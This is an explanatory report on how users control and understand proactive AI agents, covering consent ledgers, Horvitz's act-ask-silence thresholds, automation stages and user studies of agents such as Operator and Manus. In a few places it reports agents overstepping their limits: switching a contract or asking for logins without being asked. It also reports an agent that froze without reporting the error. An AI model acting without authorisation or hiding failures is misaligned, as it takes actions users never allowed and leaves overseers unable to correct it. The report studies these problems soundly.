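# What control and explanation users need over proactive autonomous agents

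## Proactive agents, user control and calibrated trust

A proactive agent is an AI system that decides, without a request, when to offer help or act for its user. To do so, it has to watch something, such as a screen, an inbox, a calendar or a set of accounts. Recent proactive agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Much of the research on them in human-computer interaction addresses a practical problem: because users didn't ask for an agent's actions, they need other ways to limit, follow and reverse them.

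Suppose a personal agent can read a woman's email and sign in to her accounts with the companies she pays each month. Her internet bill arrives, $18 higher than the last one, and she doesn't open it. The agent could stay silent, ask whether she wants a cheaper plan, or find one and switch her to it. Any of these might be right. If she knows that a discount has run out and is moving house in a month, silence suits her best, and a switch could tie her to a year's contract at the address she is leaving. If she never reads her bills and the agent stays silent, she will pay an extra $18 a month until somebody notices. The agent can see the bill, but it can learn about the move only if an email mentions it. Products already come close to this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists catching a rise in an internet bill among the uses of its personal agents, called dots.

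### What makes an agent proactive

*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive agents, which respond when the user starts an exchange, from proactive agents, which start exchanges themselves. A reactive chatbot might compare internet plans very well, but only after a user has opened the bill, been bothered by the price increase and typed a question.

An agent must do more than speak first to count as proactive. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) set four conditions. The system adds something that the user's instruction did not contain, such as an opportunity, a moment to step in, a new subgoal or a commitment to some outside action. It could have stayed silent or done something else. It chooses based on its beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the likely consequences. And it aims at a benefit that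 the user would endorse, or at one for a task they share. The definition therefore excludes a reminder to check the bill on the first of each month and a payment that goes out on a fixed date, because a preset rule leaves the system nothing to decide.

Under this definition, whether an agent is proactive depends on what the user has already told it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, presents the internet-bill service as a standing assignment in which the user tells the agent to watch the bill. An agent that then reports an increase is following instructions. It becomes proactive if it also sees a phone bill in the same inbox and suggests a cheaper contract. Even the report of an increase would be proactive for a customer who had never asked the agent to watch the bill. The difference matters for control because that customer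 has not said she wants her bills watched.

Initiative describes whether the user or the agent starts a step, and how far the agent may go on its own. The basic levels are silent, ask and act. Tang and colleagues add a fourth, assist, between ask and act, where the agent offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the user is free to ignore. For example, telling the user about a cheaper plan is assistance, while switching the plan is an action because it changes something outside the conversation. Silence counts as a level because a silent agent keeps observing and may speak later. Choosing a level means weighing the likely benefit against the interruption and errors it could cause.

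*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test bed with simulated users, implements the ask level. One component watches the user's actions and notifications with read-only tools, and either waits or proposes help. If the user declines, it goes back to watching. If the user accepts, a second component works alone until it has finished the task or found it impossible, then reports back. Nothing in the user's accounts changes without approval, but one approval can cover many steps.

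### Control before, during and after the action

The user can set limits on the agent before it acts. A perception control sets what the agent may see, hear or read. An initiative ceiling sets the most it may do unasked. A scope control sets which kinds of help or action are allowed. The woman with the internet bill might let the agent read messages from companies but not from friends, limit it to asking when she hasn't requested anything, and allow help with household bills but not with her medical insurance.

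In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built SpotMe, a browser extension that separates these three settings. It watches a person explore a public data dashboard, listens to them think aloud, and decides every 15 seconds whether to stay silent, ask or assist. Many designs offer a single setting for how proactive the system should be, so a user can't let the agent see everything without also letting it act. SpotMe's ceilings set the most the agent may do. Under a ceiling of ask, it may ask or stay silent, and under a ceiling of silence it may only watch.

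A standing rule is a permission or ban that the user sets in advance for a class of actions, for example "never sign a contract longer than one month". The agent has to get such permissions from the user and cannot infer them from habit. Tang and colleagues model them as a ledger that records which objects, purposes and actions the user has authorised and when the authorisation expires. Only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal alters the ledger. If the woman has approved the agent's last five suggestions, the agent can reasonably predict that she will approve the sixth, but that prediction does not authorise it to go ahead.

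Limits also differ in strength. SpotMe removes a disabled channel before the language model receives any input, and ordinary program code then checks the model's decision against the ceiling. A chat instruction such as "don't change my plans without asking" is weaker because the model may not comply. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of incidents with AI coding agents, finds that people treat the two kinds of limit as one boundary when signals of both appear side by side. Perceived control can therefore differ from actual control. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which even controls that had no effect on the system made people feel more in charge, so a survey that asks users whether they feel in control can't show whether the controls work.

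While an action is pending or under way, the user can answan approval prompt (a request for consent to that one action), pause the agent, or take over and finish the step by hand. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws its principles from 106 earlier papers, recommends that users be able to override or adjust an agent's initiative at any point. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause the agent at any time. A pause button helps only if the user knows the agent is acting, and an agent that works between conversations will do much of its work while nobody is looking. An approval prompt avoids that problem because the agent stops and waits, but it interrupts the user for every action it covers.

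After the agent acts, the user can undo the action, which restores the earlier state, or correct the agent, which changes what it does next time. Yan treats noticing a problem, intervening and recovering as separate steps because success at one does not guarantee the next. For example, stopping the agent prevents its next action but does not reverse what it has already done. Some actions can't be reversed from the agent's interface at all. If the provider no longer sells the woman's old plan, undo can't restore it, so users have to rely almost entirely on earlier controls for actions like this.

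### Explanations and the questions they answer

An explanation is what the agent tells the user about what it noticed, inferred, did, will do or chose not to do. It helps to sort explanations by the question the user has in mind.

*What did you see?* The agent read only this month's bill and last month's. *Why did you act?* The price rose by $18, and the same provider sells a similar plan for less. *Why did you stay silent?* The agent saw the increase but also found an email about a house move, and judged that a new contract would do harm. *What will change?* The monthly price falls, a twelve-month term begins and the old plan ends on Friday. *How do I make you behave differently?* One setting stops the agent from reading bills, and another makes it ask before it contacts a company.

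Silence is the hardest of these to explain because there is nothing on the screen to attach an explanation to. The woman who hears nothing about her bill cannot tell whether the agent judged the increase harmless, missed it or stopped running. SpotMe addresses this with a log called the Audit panel, which covers visible help and selected decisions to stay silent. Each entry lists what each channel captured, how the system interpreted the situation, which kind of support it considered, how it weighed acting against holding back, and whether a user's setting blocked the help. Khan and colleagues describe these entries as an account written for users, not a trace of the model's internal reasoning. This distinction matters for any explanation from a language model, since a plausible reason for an action may not be what produced it.

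Explanations matter for control because users choose settings based on their mental model, which is their beliefs about what the agent can do, how it decides and what limits it. Someone who believes the agent reads only bills has no reason to look for a control over what it perceives. If she later learns it reads everything, she may switch off more than she needs to.

### Calibrated trust and how researchers measure reliance

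Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, distinguishes the two because one often occurs without the other. A person can think highly of a system that merely tends to agree with them, and another can depend on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task in hand. An agent's reliability can differ between tasks. For example, it may spot nearly every price increase but choose badly among new plans. Zhu and colleagues ask designers to calibrate trust, rather than maximise it, before people start working with an agent.

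Users over-rely on an agent when they accept its work or action although it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject or redo work that is right. For example, if an agent proposes 100 actions and 80 are right, a user who accepts them all over-relies on the agent in 20 cases, and a user who rejects them all under-relies on it in 80.

| Agent's proposals | User accepts | User rejects | Error rate |
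|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right | 76 | 4 | Under-reliance: 4 of 80, or 5% |
| 20 wrong | 15 | 5 | Over-reliance: 15 of 20, or 75% |

This user accepts 91 of the 100 proposals, including three-quarters of the bad ones. Her checking stops five bad actions and blocks four good ones, so she decides correctly 81 times, compared with 80 if she had approved everything unread. A product team that looked only at her acceptance rate might be pleased and miss how little her checking helps.

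Agreement rates do not show such differences. If two users each accept 80 of these proposals, one may accept exactly the 80 right ones and make no errors, while the other accepts all 20 wrong ones and 60 of the right ones, which means over-reliance of 100% and under-reliance of 25%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that appropriate reliance requires both using good outputs and refusing bad ones, and that researchers often measure the two separately.

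The example also shows that calibrated trust alone does not enable a user to catch the agent's errors. Suppose she knows that the agent is right four times in five but cannot tell the good proposals from the bad. If all errors are equally bad, her best policy is to accept every proposal, which makes her over-reliance 100%. To do better, she needs information about the particular case, such as the length of the new contract. Explanations might supply it, but Raees and Papangelis report that explanations have often led people to accept wrong advice.

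A stricter measure takes into account what people would have decided without the AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right rejected bad advice. This excludes cases in which the person and the AI already agreed.

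The method does not suit proactive agents well. The woman had made no decision about her internet plan before the agent raised it, so there is no first answer to compare with. Raees and Papangelis note that all the standard measures assume a person makes the final decision. That is true when an agent asks before acting, but when it acts first, "accepting" may only mean failing to notice. The hundred proposals also leave out any increase that the agent overlooked.

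### What different kinds of evidence can show

Interviews and surveys record what people say they want and why, which usage logs do not. But few people have much experience with proactive assistants on which to base their answers. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that draws on sensor data, 90% of the 20 participants had never used a proactive assistant. Zhu and colleagues also cite research in which the preferences people stated at the start of a session often differed from what they then did, and drifted over time.

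Choices made in a session are closer to behaviour, because the participant has used the agent and operated real controls. Khan and colleagues had 16 people use SpotMe for about 90 minutes on a researcher's computer, with no one's private email at stake, and then choose the settings they imagined wanting on their own computers. They treat the answers as reasoning in that situation, not as stable preferences.

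Experiments that measure performance can show whether a design changes the error rates in the table above, which users may be unable to judge. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, many of them crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, so it is unclear whether the results apply to experienced users and real AI systems. According to *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), researchers have validated the common usability questionnaires only on systems that wait for the user, and evaluations often overlook timing and consent to unsolicited actions.

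Abbas and colleagues studied daily use by giving 12 graduate students a planning coach that started a conversation every morning and evening for 14 days. Across the 336 conversations, students sometimes accepted or negotiated its suggestions, and at other times resisted or lost interest. A single session would have shown little of this. But the students were few and similar to each other, and the coach only talked with them and could not make changes to their accounts.

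Failure reports show how a control broke, often in more detail than an experiment could ethically produce. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about coding agents, choosing those documented well enough to trace from the user's expectation to the damage. These cases can establish that a certain kind of breakdown happens and how it unfolds, but not how often, because Yan selected them for their detail and sessions in which nothing went wrong produced no complaints.

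## Theories of when an agent should act, ask or stay silent

Arguments about proactive agents predate language models. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated whether software should take the initiative for its users. Two years later Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published a rule for when an agent should stay silent, ask or act. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into stages and proposed that designers set the level of automation separately for each one.

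### Shneiderman and Maes on control and delegation

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from a debate between Shneiderman and Maes. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse each step. His central concern was responsibility, and he argued that people will take responsibility for what they do with a system if they can see what it is doing and predict how it will respond.

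One of Shneiderman's demonstrations plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Many had waited far longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. The plot also showed odd lines of points, which his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found a group of young people brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person can spot at a glance.

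In a 1994 article quoted in *Agents*, lecture notes from Brandeis University, Maes objected that direct manipulation makes users start every task and monitor every event. By 1997 the web was changing constantly, untrained people were using it, and they had more and more to keep track of. Maes said that overloaded people delegate to assistants and would have to delegate to software too. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months. The agent negotiated within these limits, which this report calls standing rules.

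Maes responded to the criticism that well-designed visual interfaces serve people better than agents, saying that she wouldn't fix her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She also addressed the separate charge that using agents means giving up all control, saying that she didn't mind leaving the details to a mechanic as long as he did the job more or less satisfactorily. But a driver takes her car to the mechanic and says what is wrong with it. The woman with the internet bill has asked for nothing, so her agent is more like a mechanic who replaces a gearbox without being asked. Shneiderman's approach also has trouble with her case, because even an excellent display of her household spending helps only if she looks at it, and she hasn't opened the bill.

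Both made concessions. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must be able to bypass them, and that users should never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive software could work below the surface if the part people used stayed predictable, as a car engine adjusts itself while the accelerator does what the driver expects. That concession applies better to an agent that sorts search results than to one that signs contracts, because the user soon sees the effects of a new contract.

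Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about responsibility. Shneiderman thought that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encouraged people to blame the computer. Maes answered that people should take responsibility for their agents as they do for other software they run. But in a 1995 interview, which Rogers quotes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes had already predicted questions about who is responsible when an agent buys something its user doesn't want.

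Shneiderman added that a colleague had used his autofocus camera to photograph one of the debates. Nearly every picture came out blurred because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining this, and thought the photographer and the manufacturer might share the blame. The photographer had the wrong mental model of the camera, and the camera gave him no explanation that would have corrected it.

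When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she worked on problems where mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Shneiderman said operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on how often the agent guesses wrong and how much harm a wrong guess does, and neither speaker offered a way to weigh the two.

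The debate has continued. UIST's conference announcement *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026) advertised a rematch for 4 November 2026 and said that neither side had won the original. Shneiderman's position has moved a little. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (March 2026), he accepts that users might start with a request in ordinary language, as long as control panels then show them the other possibilities and let them reverse their choices easily.

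### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

Horvitz took neither side in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, and Abbas and colleagues report that he called the opposition a "false dichotomy". His test case was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that she wants to schedule something. It then does nothing, asks her, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment for her to correct. The estimate comes from a text classifier that Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

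To choose among the options, the agent compares their expected utilities. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds the results. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

Expected value of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

The formulas for silence and asking have the same form. Each gives a straight line when plotted against p, and the agent picks the option whose line is highest at its current estimate of p. The thresholds are the values of p at which the highest line changes.

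For the internet bill, suppose staying silent is worth 0. Switching to the cheaper plan is worth +10 if the woman wants it and −30 if she doesn't, since an unwanted contract could tie her to an address she is leaving. If p is the probability that she wants the switch, the expected value of acting is 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30. This is above zero only when p is more than 0.75, or odds better than three to one, because the possible harm is three times the possible benefit.

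Asking carries a penalty of 2, for the interruption and the effort of answering. If she answers carefully, she approves the switch when she wants it and refuses when she doesn't.

| Agent's choice | She wants the switch | She doesn't want it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 | 10p − 2 |
| Act | 10 | −30 | 40p − 30 |

Asking beats silence when 10p − 2 is above 0, which means p is above 0.20. Acting beats asking when 40p − 30 is above 10p − 2, which means p is above about 0.93. The agent should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.20, act when it is above about 0.93, and ask in between, even if it is 90% sure.

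The size of the saving has no effect on the upper threshold, above which the agent acts without asking. A careful user would approve a good switch anyway, so skipping the prompt gains the agent only the 2 points it would lose by asking, and risks a loss of 30 with probability 1 − p. A larger saving does give the agent more reason to ask rather than stay silent.

Making the action reversible lowers the upper threshold. If undo cuts the harm of an unwanted switch from 30 to 5, acting is worth 15p − 5, which is better than asking when p is above 0.60. This assumes that the woman notices the switch and undoes it. If she misses half of the unwanted switches and suffers the full harm from those, the average harm is 17.5 and the threshold rises back to about 0.89. An undo button therefore justifies much less action without asking if the user isn't told what the agent has done.

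Horvitz lets all these values change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when the screen is big enough that a new window covers nothing important. Silence and prompts both do more harm when she is in a hurry. If the woman is busy and the harm of a prompt rises from 2 to 6, the agent should stay silent up to a probability of 0.60, ask only between 0.60 and 0.80, and act above that. More harmful prompts therefore favour silence when the agent is unsure, and acting without permission when it is fairly sure.

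The agent can also wait for a better moment. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waits longer to offer help when a message is longer.

Other learning agents of the 1990s made a suggestion when their confidence passed a "tell-me" threshold and acted when it passed a higher "do-it" threshold. Horvitz's contribution was to derive such thresholds from how much the user values each outcome. SpotMe, the browser extension from Khan and colleagues, similarly weighs the downsides of possible outcomes.

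### What happens when users approve without reading

Suppose the woman now approves half of the switches she doesn't want, instead of refusing them all, because she is tired or because the last ten prompts were fine. An unwanted proposal then loses 2 points for the prompt plus, on average, half of the 30 points for an unwanted switch, which makes 17. Asking is worth 8p − 17(1 − p), or 25p − 17, so it beats silence only when p is above 0.68. At p = 0.50, asking now loses 4.5 points, whereas it gained 3 when she read carefully.

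| Assumption | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answers, harm of 30 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.93 | Above 0.93 |
| Careful answers, undo cuts harm to 5 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
| Half of unwanted switches approved, harm of 30 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.87 | Above 0.87 |
| Half approved, undo cuts harm to 5 | Below 0.33 | Never | Above 0.33 |

Careless approval also lowers the threshold for acting, from 0.93 to 0.87, because a prompt causes the same loss as before but now prevents only half the harm. The agent should therefore act more freely for a user who checks less, even though this seems perverse. If undo also works, asking is never the best choice in this example, because every prompt would cause a loss of 2 to prevent an average loss of only 2.5, and only in the cases where the switch was unwanted.

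With the full harm of 30, asking is not worthwhile at any p once users approve more than about 73% of unwanted switches. The user in the earlier reliance table accepted 15 of 20 wrong proposals, or 75%. An agent that always asks would protect users like her very little, even though asking looks like a safeguard.

A designer may be able to lower the rate of careless approval with fewer or clearer prompts. The rule treats that rate as fixed, so it does not by itself justify having such an agent act without asking. The rate can also rise. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that current agent designs hinder effective oversight and that long use of AI erodes the abilities oversight requires. This is a position paper and gives no number for the formula. If Passi is right, though, each prompt also reduces the user's attention to later ones, and Horvitz's rule leaves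 out that harm because it covers one decision at a time.

### Stages and levels of automation

An agent uses Horvitz's rule to decide how to respond after it has read the bill, compared the plans and chosen one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separate those steps. In their model, a designer can automate four kinds of work to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

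The model bases its degrees on an older ten-level scale by Sheridan and William Verplank. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. Above that, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it acts and ignores the person. The level with a time limit is a problem for proactive agents because the person may not see the message in time. "I'll switch your plan on Friday unless you object" gives real control to someone who reads it by Friday, but amounts to acting without permission if they leave their mail unopened.

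Two people can want different kinds of help from the same agent. A woman might want it to monitor everything without signing anything, while her neighbour might keep it out of his email but happily let it handle his paperwork.

| Stage | The woman's agent | Her neighbour's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads her whole inbox | Reads only the bills he forwards |
| Analysing | Compares all available plans | Compares all available plans |
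| Deciding | Lists three plans and lets her choose | Picks a plan |
| Acting | Leaves her to sign up | Signs him up |

On a single autonomy slider from low to high, both agents would probably land somewhere in the middle, but no position would suit either user. A setting high enough to let the woman's agent read her whole inbox would also let it sign contracts for her. A setting low enough to keep the neighbour's agent out of his inbox would leave him doing his own paperwork. With a single slider, people have to trade privacy against delegation when they may want a lot of both.

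A perception control limits what the agent gathers, and an initiative ceiling mainly limits what it decides and does. Analysis is harder to control because much of it is invisible, and it can shape a decision that formally belongs to the user. If the agent lists three new plans but not her current one, the woman still chooses, but only which plan to switch to.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo apply the model to soldiers who supervise several robotic vehicles. They recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and treat decisions separately. That advice does not transfer easily to personal agents. An operator usually wants as much sensor data as the system can collect, whereas the woman may object to an agent reading her friends' letters, because this can harm her even if the agent never uses them.

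The stages also overlap. For example, an agent may have to sign in to a provider's website and request a quote for a new plan, which is both gathering information and acting. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, agree with fellow researcher David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in real systems. The four stages are more reliable as a list of what needs separate settings than as a prediction of what people will do with them.

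### Who sets the values, and what the rule leaves out

Somebody has to choose the utilities that determine the thresholds for the bill. LookOut comes with default utilities, and users can replace them or set the two thresholds directly. As Horvitz points out, a threshold set by hand still implies a set of utilities. If the woman tells her agent to act only when it is 99% sure, and still rates a prompt at −2, she implies a rating of −200 for an unwanted switch, which makes it twenty times as bad as a good switch is good. She may well feel that way about contracts, but few people would probably work this out from a settings page.

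Most users will probably keep the defaults, so the company that writes them decides how much weight harm gets. A default can be wrong for someone even when nobody intends it. Suppose the company assumes that customers can easily reverse a switch and sets the harm at 5. The agent then acts whenever p is at least 0.60. For the woman who is about to move, the harm is 30, so at p = 0.70 she loses 2 points on average if the agent acts and gains 5 if it asks. The company's interests may also differ from hers, for example if it earns the same commission whether or not she wanted the switch.

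Errors in p cause similar trouble. If the agent estimates p at 0.95 in cases where users want the switch only 70% of the time, it calculates that acting is worth 8 and asking 7.5, so it acts to gain half a point. In reality, acting is worth −2 and asking 5, so the agent does 7 points worse by acting. Near the upper threshold, the agent gains little by skipping the prompt and can lose much more if it is overconfident, so it is sensible to ask somewhat more often than the formula requires.

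Badly judged offers of help were a familiar problem before language models. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) cites Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, as an overzealous agent that frustrated its users. Errors can also make people less likely to use an agent later. *Automation*, a chapter of an introduction to human-computer interaction, describes an experiment by Roy and colleagues with a simulated crane, in which people's perception of the automation's accuracy affected whether they chose to use it.

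LookOut had unusually good evidence for estimating p because it could observe whether a user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, which most office workers do often. People change internet providers much less often, so an agent would have to rely on what other customers did. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate could then be wrong for this woman. If 95 out of 100 customers with similar inboxes want the switch, 0.95 is correct, but she can still be one of the other five because she is moving and has told nobody by email. A prompt lets her tell the agent about the move.

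A high p also does not give the agent permission to act, which Tang and colleagues track separately. The utility rule can choose among the actions a user has allowed, but it cannot determine which actions those are.

Finally, some people want to make certain decisions themselves, whatever the result. Shneiderman argued that users want to feel they did the job themselves, and the press release for the debate's Atlanta round at CHI 97 (1997) listed control and a sense of accomplishment as what most people want. The formula can include this preference. Suppose the woman values making the choice herself at 3 points, which she loses whenever the agent acts without asking. She loses only 2 points when it asks, so asking is better than acting even when p is 1, and her agent should never switch her plan without asking, however well it knows her.

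If the value assigned to deciding for oneself is large enough, it can justify any preference for control after the fact, so including it helps only if researchers can measure it separately. This value also varies between people and tasks, and it can be negative. Maes remarked, for example, that people choosing a film sometimes want to be couch potatoes and wait for a suggestion.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that giving users more direct control doesn't always make them view an AI more favourably. Its 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles and paid for both time and help out of a small budget. In one condition, they pressed a button whenever they wanted the AI to make some moves. In the other, they chose an idle time before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in if they did nothing for that long. The same algorithm supplied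 the moves, and people performed about equally well in both conditions, but they viewed the AI more favourably when it stepped in by itself. So people's opinion of an agent can depend on how it provides help as well as on the result, and a calculation based only on outcomes would miss this. However, the participants with the timer had set the conditions for intervention themselves, and a puzzle move is not a binding commitment like a twelve-month contract.

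## What people say they want in interviews and surveys

To apply Horvitz's rule, a designer needs to know how much harm an unwanted action does and how much a prompt annoys the user. Researchers have used storyboards, questionnaires and trial sessions to ask people about this, most of whom had little or no experience of agents that act unasked.

### Storyboards of assistants that speak first

Early studies of unrequested help concerned smart speakers, which at the time answered questions but did not start conversations. In *Understanding Circumstances for Desirable Proactive Behaviour of Voice Assistants*, Zargham, Reicherts and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people storyboards of a voice assistant that speaks up unprompted in everyday situations. The participants ranked nine scenarios, including a meeting reminder and an emergency, by how useful, how appropriate and how invasive the assistant's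 behaviour was. These rankings can differ, since an assistant that overhears a couple planning a trip and offers to book it may be both useful and invasive.

Many participants saw benefits in an assistant that speaks up about urgent or critical matters, but they worried that it would intrude, disturb them when they had company and leave them with less control over what happened. Their rankings of the nine scenarios don't show how strong these feelings were, because someone who would accept every scenario could rank them in the same order as someone who would reject them all.

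Zargham's doctoral thesis, *Expanding Speech Interaction for Domestic Activities* (2024), combines this study with two others on proactive assistants. People found unprompted speech more suitable when they were alone and highly inappropriate when it interrupted a conversation. They preferred short, polite messages and disliked surprises, so Zargham recommends a cue before the assistant speaks, except perhaps in an emergency. In a study of humour, people did not want jokes about health, work or money. By these standards, a speaker should wait until the woman is alone to mention her internet bill, because the extra $18 is not urgent and does not concern her dinner guests.

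An earlier field study, *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021), tested a modified Google Home with 13 people for three weeks. One participant liked being able to say "no" at an inconvenient moment, according to *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which later re-ran the study with simulated users. This fits the storyboard findings, since an offer that people can easily refuse takes away less of their control.

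Later studies confirm that people worry about losing control, but what they want to control has changed. A smart speaker that talks at the wrong moment is mostly a distraction, while an agent that can click, pay and send messages can do lasting harm. Recent studies therefore focus less on when an agent may speak and more on what it may do.

### Trying out agents that act

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* studied 31 people using two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, in hour-long video sessions. The 23 men and 8 women all came from the United States. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each did two of three tasks while thinking aloud: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on their own development.

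The researchers had checked beforehand that the agents could do these tasks, and participants generally completed them and liked the agents. Average scores on a standard 100-point usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91, depending on the agent and task. Even so, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot.

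The study groups people's difficulties into five barriers. Users' mental models did not match the agents' behaviour. For example, some people typed only the first step of a plan, and the agent treated it as the whole job. The agents presumed trust they had not earned, asking for account logins or choosing hotels without first asking what the user liked. They suited only one style of collaboration, in which the user hands over the job and stays out of it. They produced more text than people could take in. The agents also often failed to detect that they were stuck. Operator generally froze without an error message, and one user blamed the delay on their own ignorance.

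For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher in another room secretly play the agent, which gave them more control over what went wrong. The participants were 20 employees of a large technology company who had at least read about such agents or seen demonstrations. They typed commands and watched the "agent" use a holiday-rental or shopping website. Of the six tasks, one went smoothly and one was ambiguous. The agent got stuck in a loop in a third and picked the wrong option in a fourth. The last two involved spending money and contacting a person.

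In both studies the user gave the agent a task, so neither tested an agent that starts tasks unasked. But an agent working on a request still makes many choices the user did not specify, and people had firm views about which of these it could make alone. They would probably be at least as strict with an agent they had not asked to do anything.

### Which steps people want to approve

Cheng and colleagues' participants consistently wanted the agent to get explicit permission before doing anything irreversible, and one mentioned purchases that can't be cancelled. Another thought people would soon let an agent pay for pizza, once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over large purchases. This fits Horvitz's rule that an agent must be surer before it acts alone when a mistake would do more harm.

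Some answers depended on things other than money. People wanted the agent to hand control back whenever it had to communicate with someone, even if the user was away. A message to the wrong person may be hard to take back even if it costs nothing. One participant found it "a bit scary" when the agent was about to start a voice call with customer service, and expected the agent to ask first whether this was a good time.

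Unfamiliarity also affected how much control people wanted. One participant gave the example of registering a bus card for the first time. Although the stakes are low, the participant would still want to go through it step by step because the website and procedure are unfamiliar. A control based only on price or danger would let the agent do the whole registration without asking.

People disagreed about how early the agent should ask for approval. One person wanted no prompts until the last click, after the agent had logged in and added a payment method. Another wanted to approve every risky step, including logging in, creating an account and changing personal information. A single prompt at the end interrupts less, but it comes after the agent has shared data. In the internet-bill example, the woman could refuse the new contract at the last click, but the new provider would still have her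 name and address.

Participants also disagreed about how the agent should handle ambiguous instructions. Some were happy for it to guess when the options were similar or when it could use information it already had. One compared this to a human assistant who knows which city the boss is in. Another objected that if the agent guessed wrong and took a user straight to product B, the user might never learn that product A exists. This matters most when people are still exploring, because a prompt then shows them the alternatives as well as giving them a chance to refuse.

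One idea was that the agent should detect whether the user is paying attention. It could ask more questions while she is there and, while she is away, make low-risk decisions itself and report them later. A question is less disruptive to someone already looking at the screen. But an absent user takes longer to notice and undo a mistake, so the idea suits only actions she can still reverse when she returns.

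### Stopping, taking over and going back

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to intervene while an agent is working. The user can stop or pause it, take over and do a step by hand, demonstrate an action for it to generalise from, or have it resume from an earlier step.

The list shows what designers thought users might need. The team drew its wider catalogue of design choices from eleven existing agents, added some features the researchers had imagined, and revised it after interviews with eight practitioners. The team checked it with users only after that. Those 20 users were the same people as in Cheng and colleagues' study, so the two papers count as one test of the list.

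Of the four, stopping the agent has the clearest support. Many of the 20 participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and they commonly wanted to then give it a new instruction. When the agent could not find a product in the right shade of yellow, one participant wanted to stop it, tell it to forget the colour and let it carry on. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, one user asked for a pause button in case the agent went "off the rails", and another wanted a stop button to limit how long it worked on each prompt. Some users of Manus didn't send corrections while it was working because they feared losing its progress.

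Taking over was more confusing. When Operator prompted people to take control and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted a clear sign of who was in control, such as a dimmed screen while the agent worked. One imagined taking over briefly and then pressing a "done" button, and the agent would learn from what the user had done. This comes close to teaching the agent by demonstration, which people otherwise said little about.

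People also wanted to return to the point where the agent went wrong without repeating everything before it. One suggested showing the agent's decisions as a tree, so that a user could pick an earlier branch and send the agent down it. This would work well for choosing among holiday rentals, but it would not cancel a booking, because returning the agent to an earlier page does not undo the transaction with the rental company.

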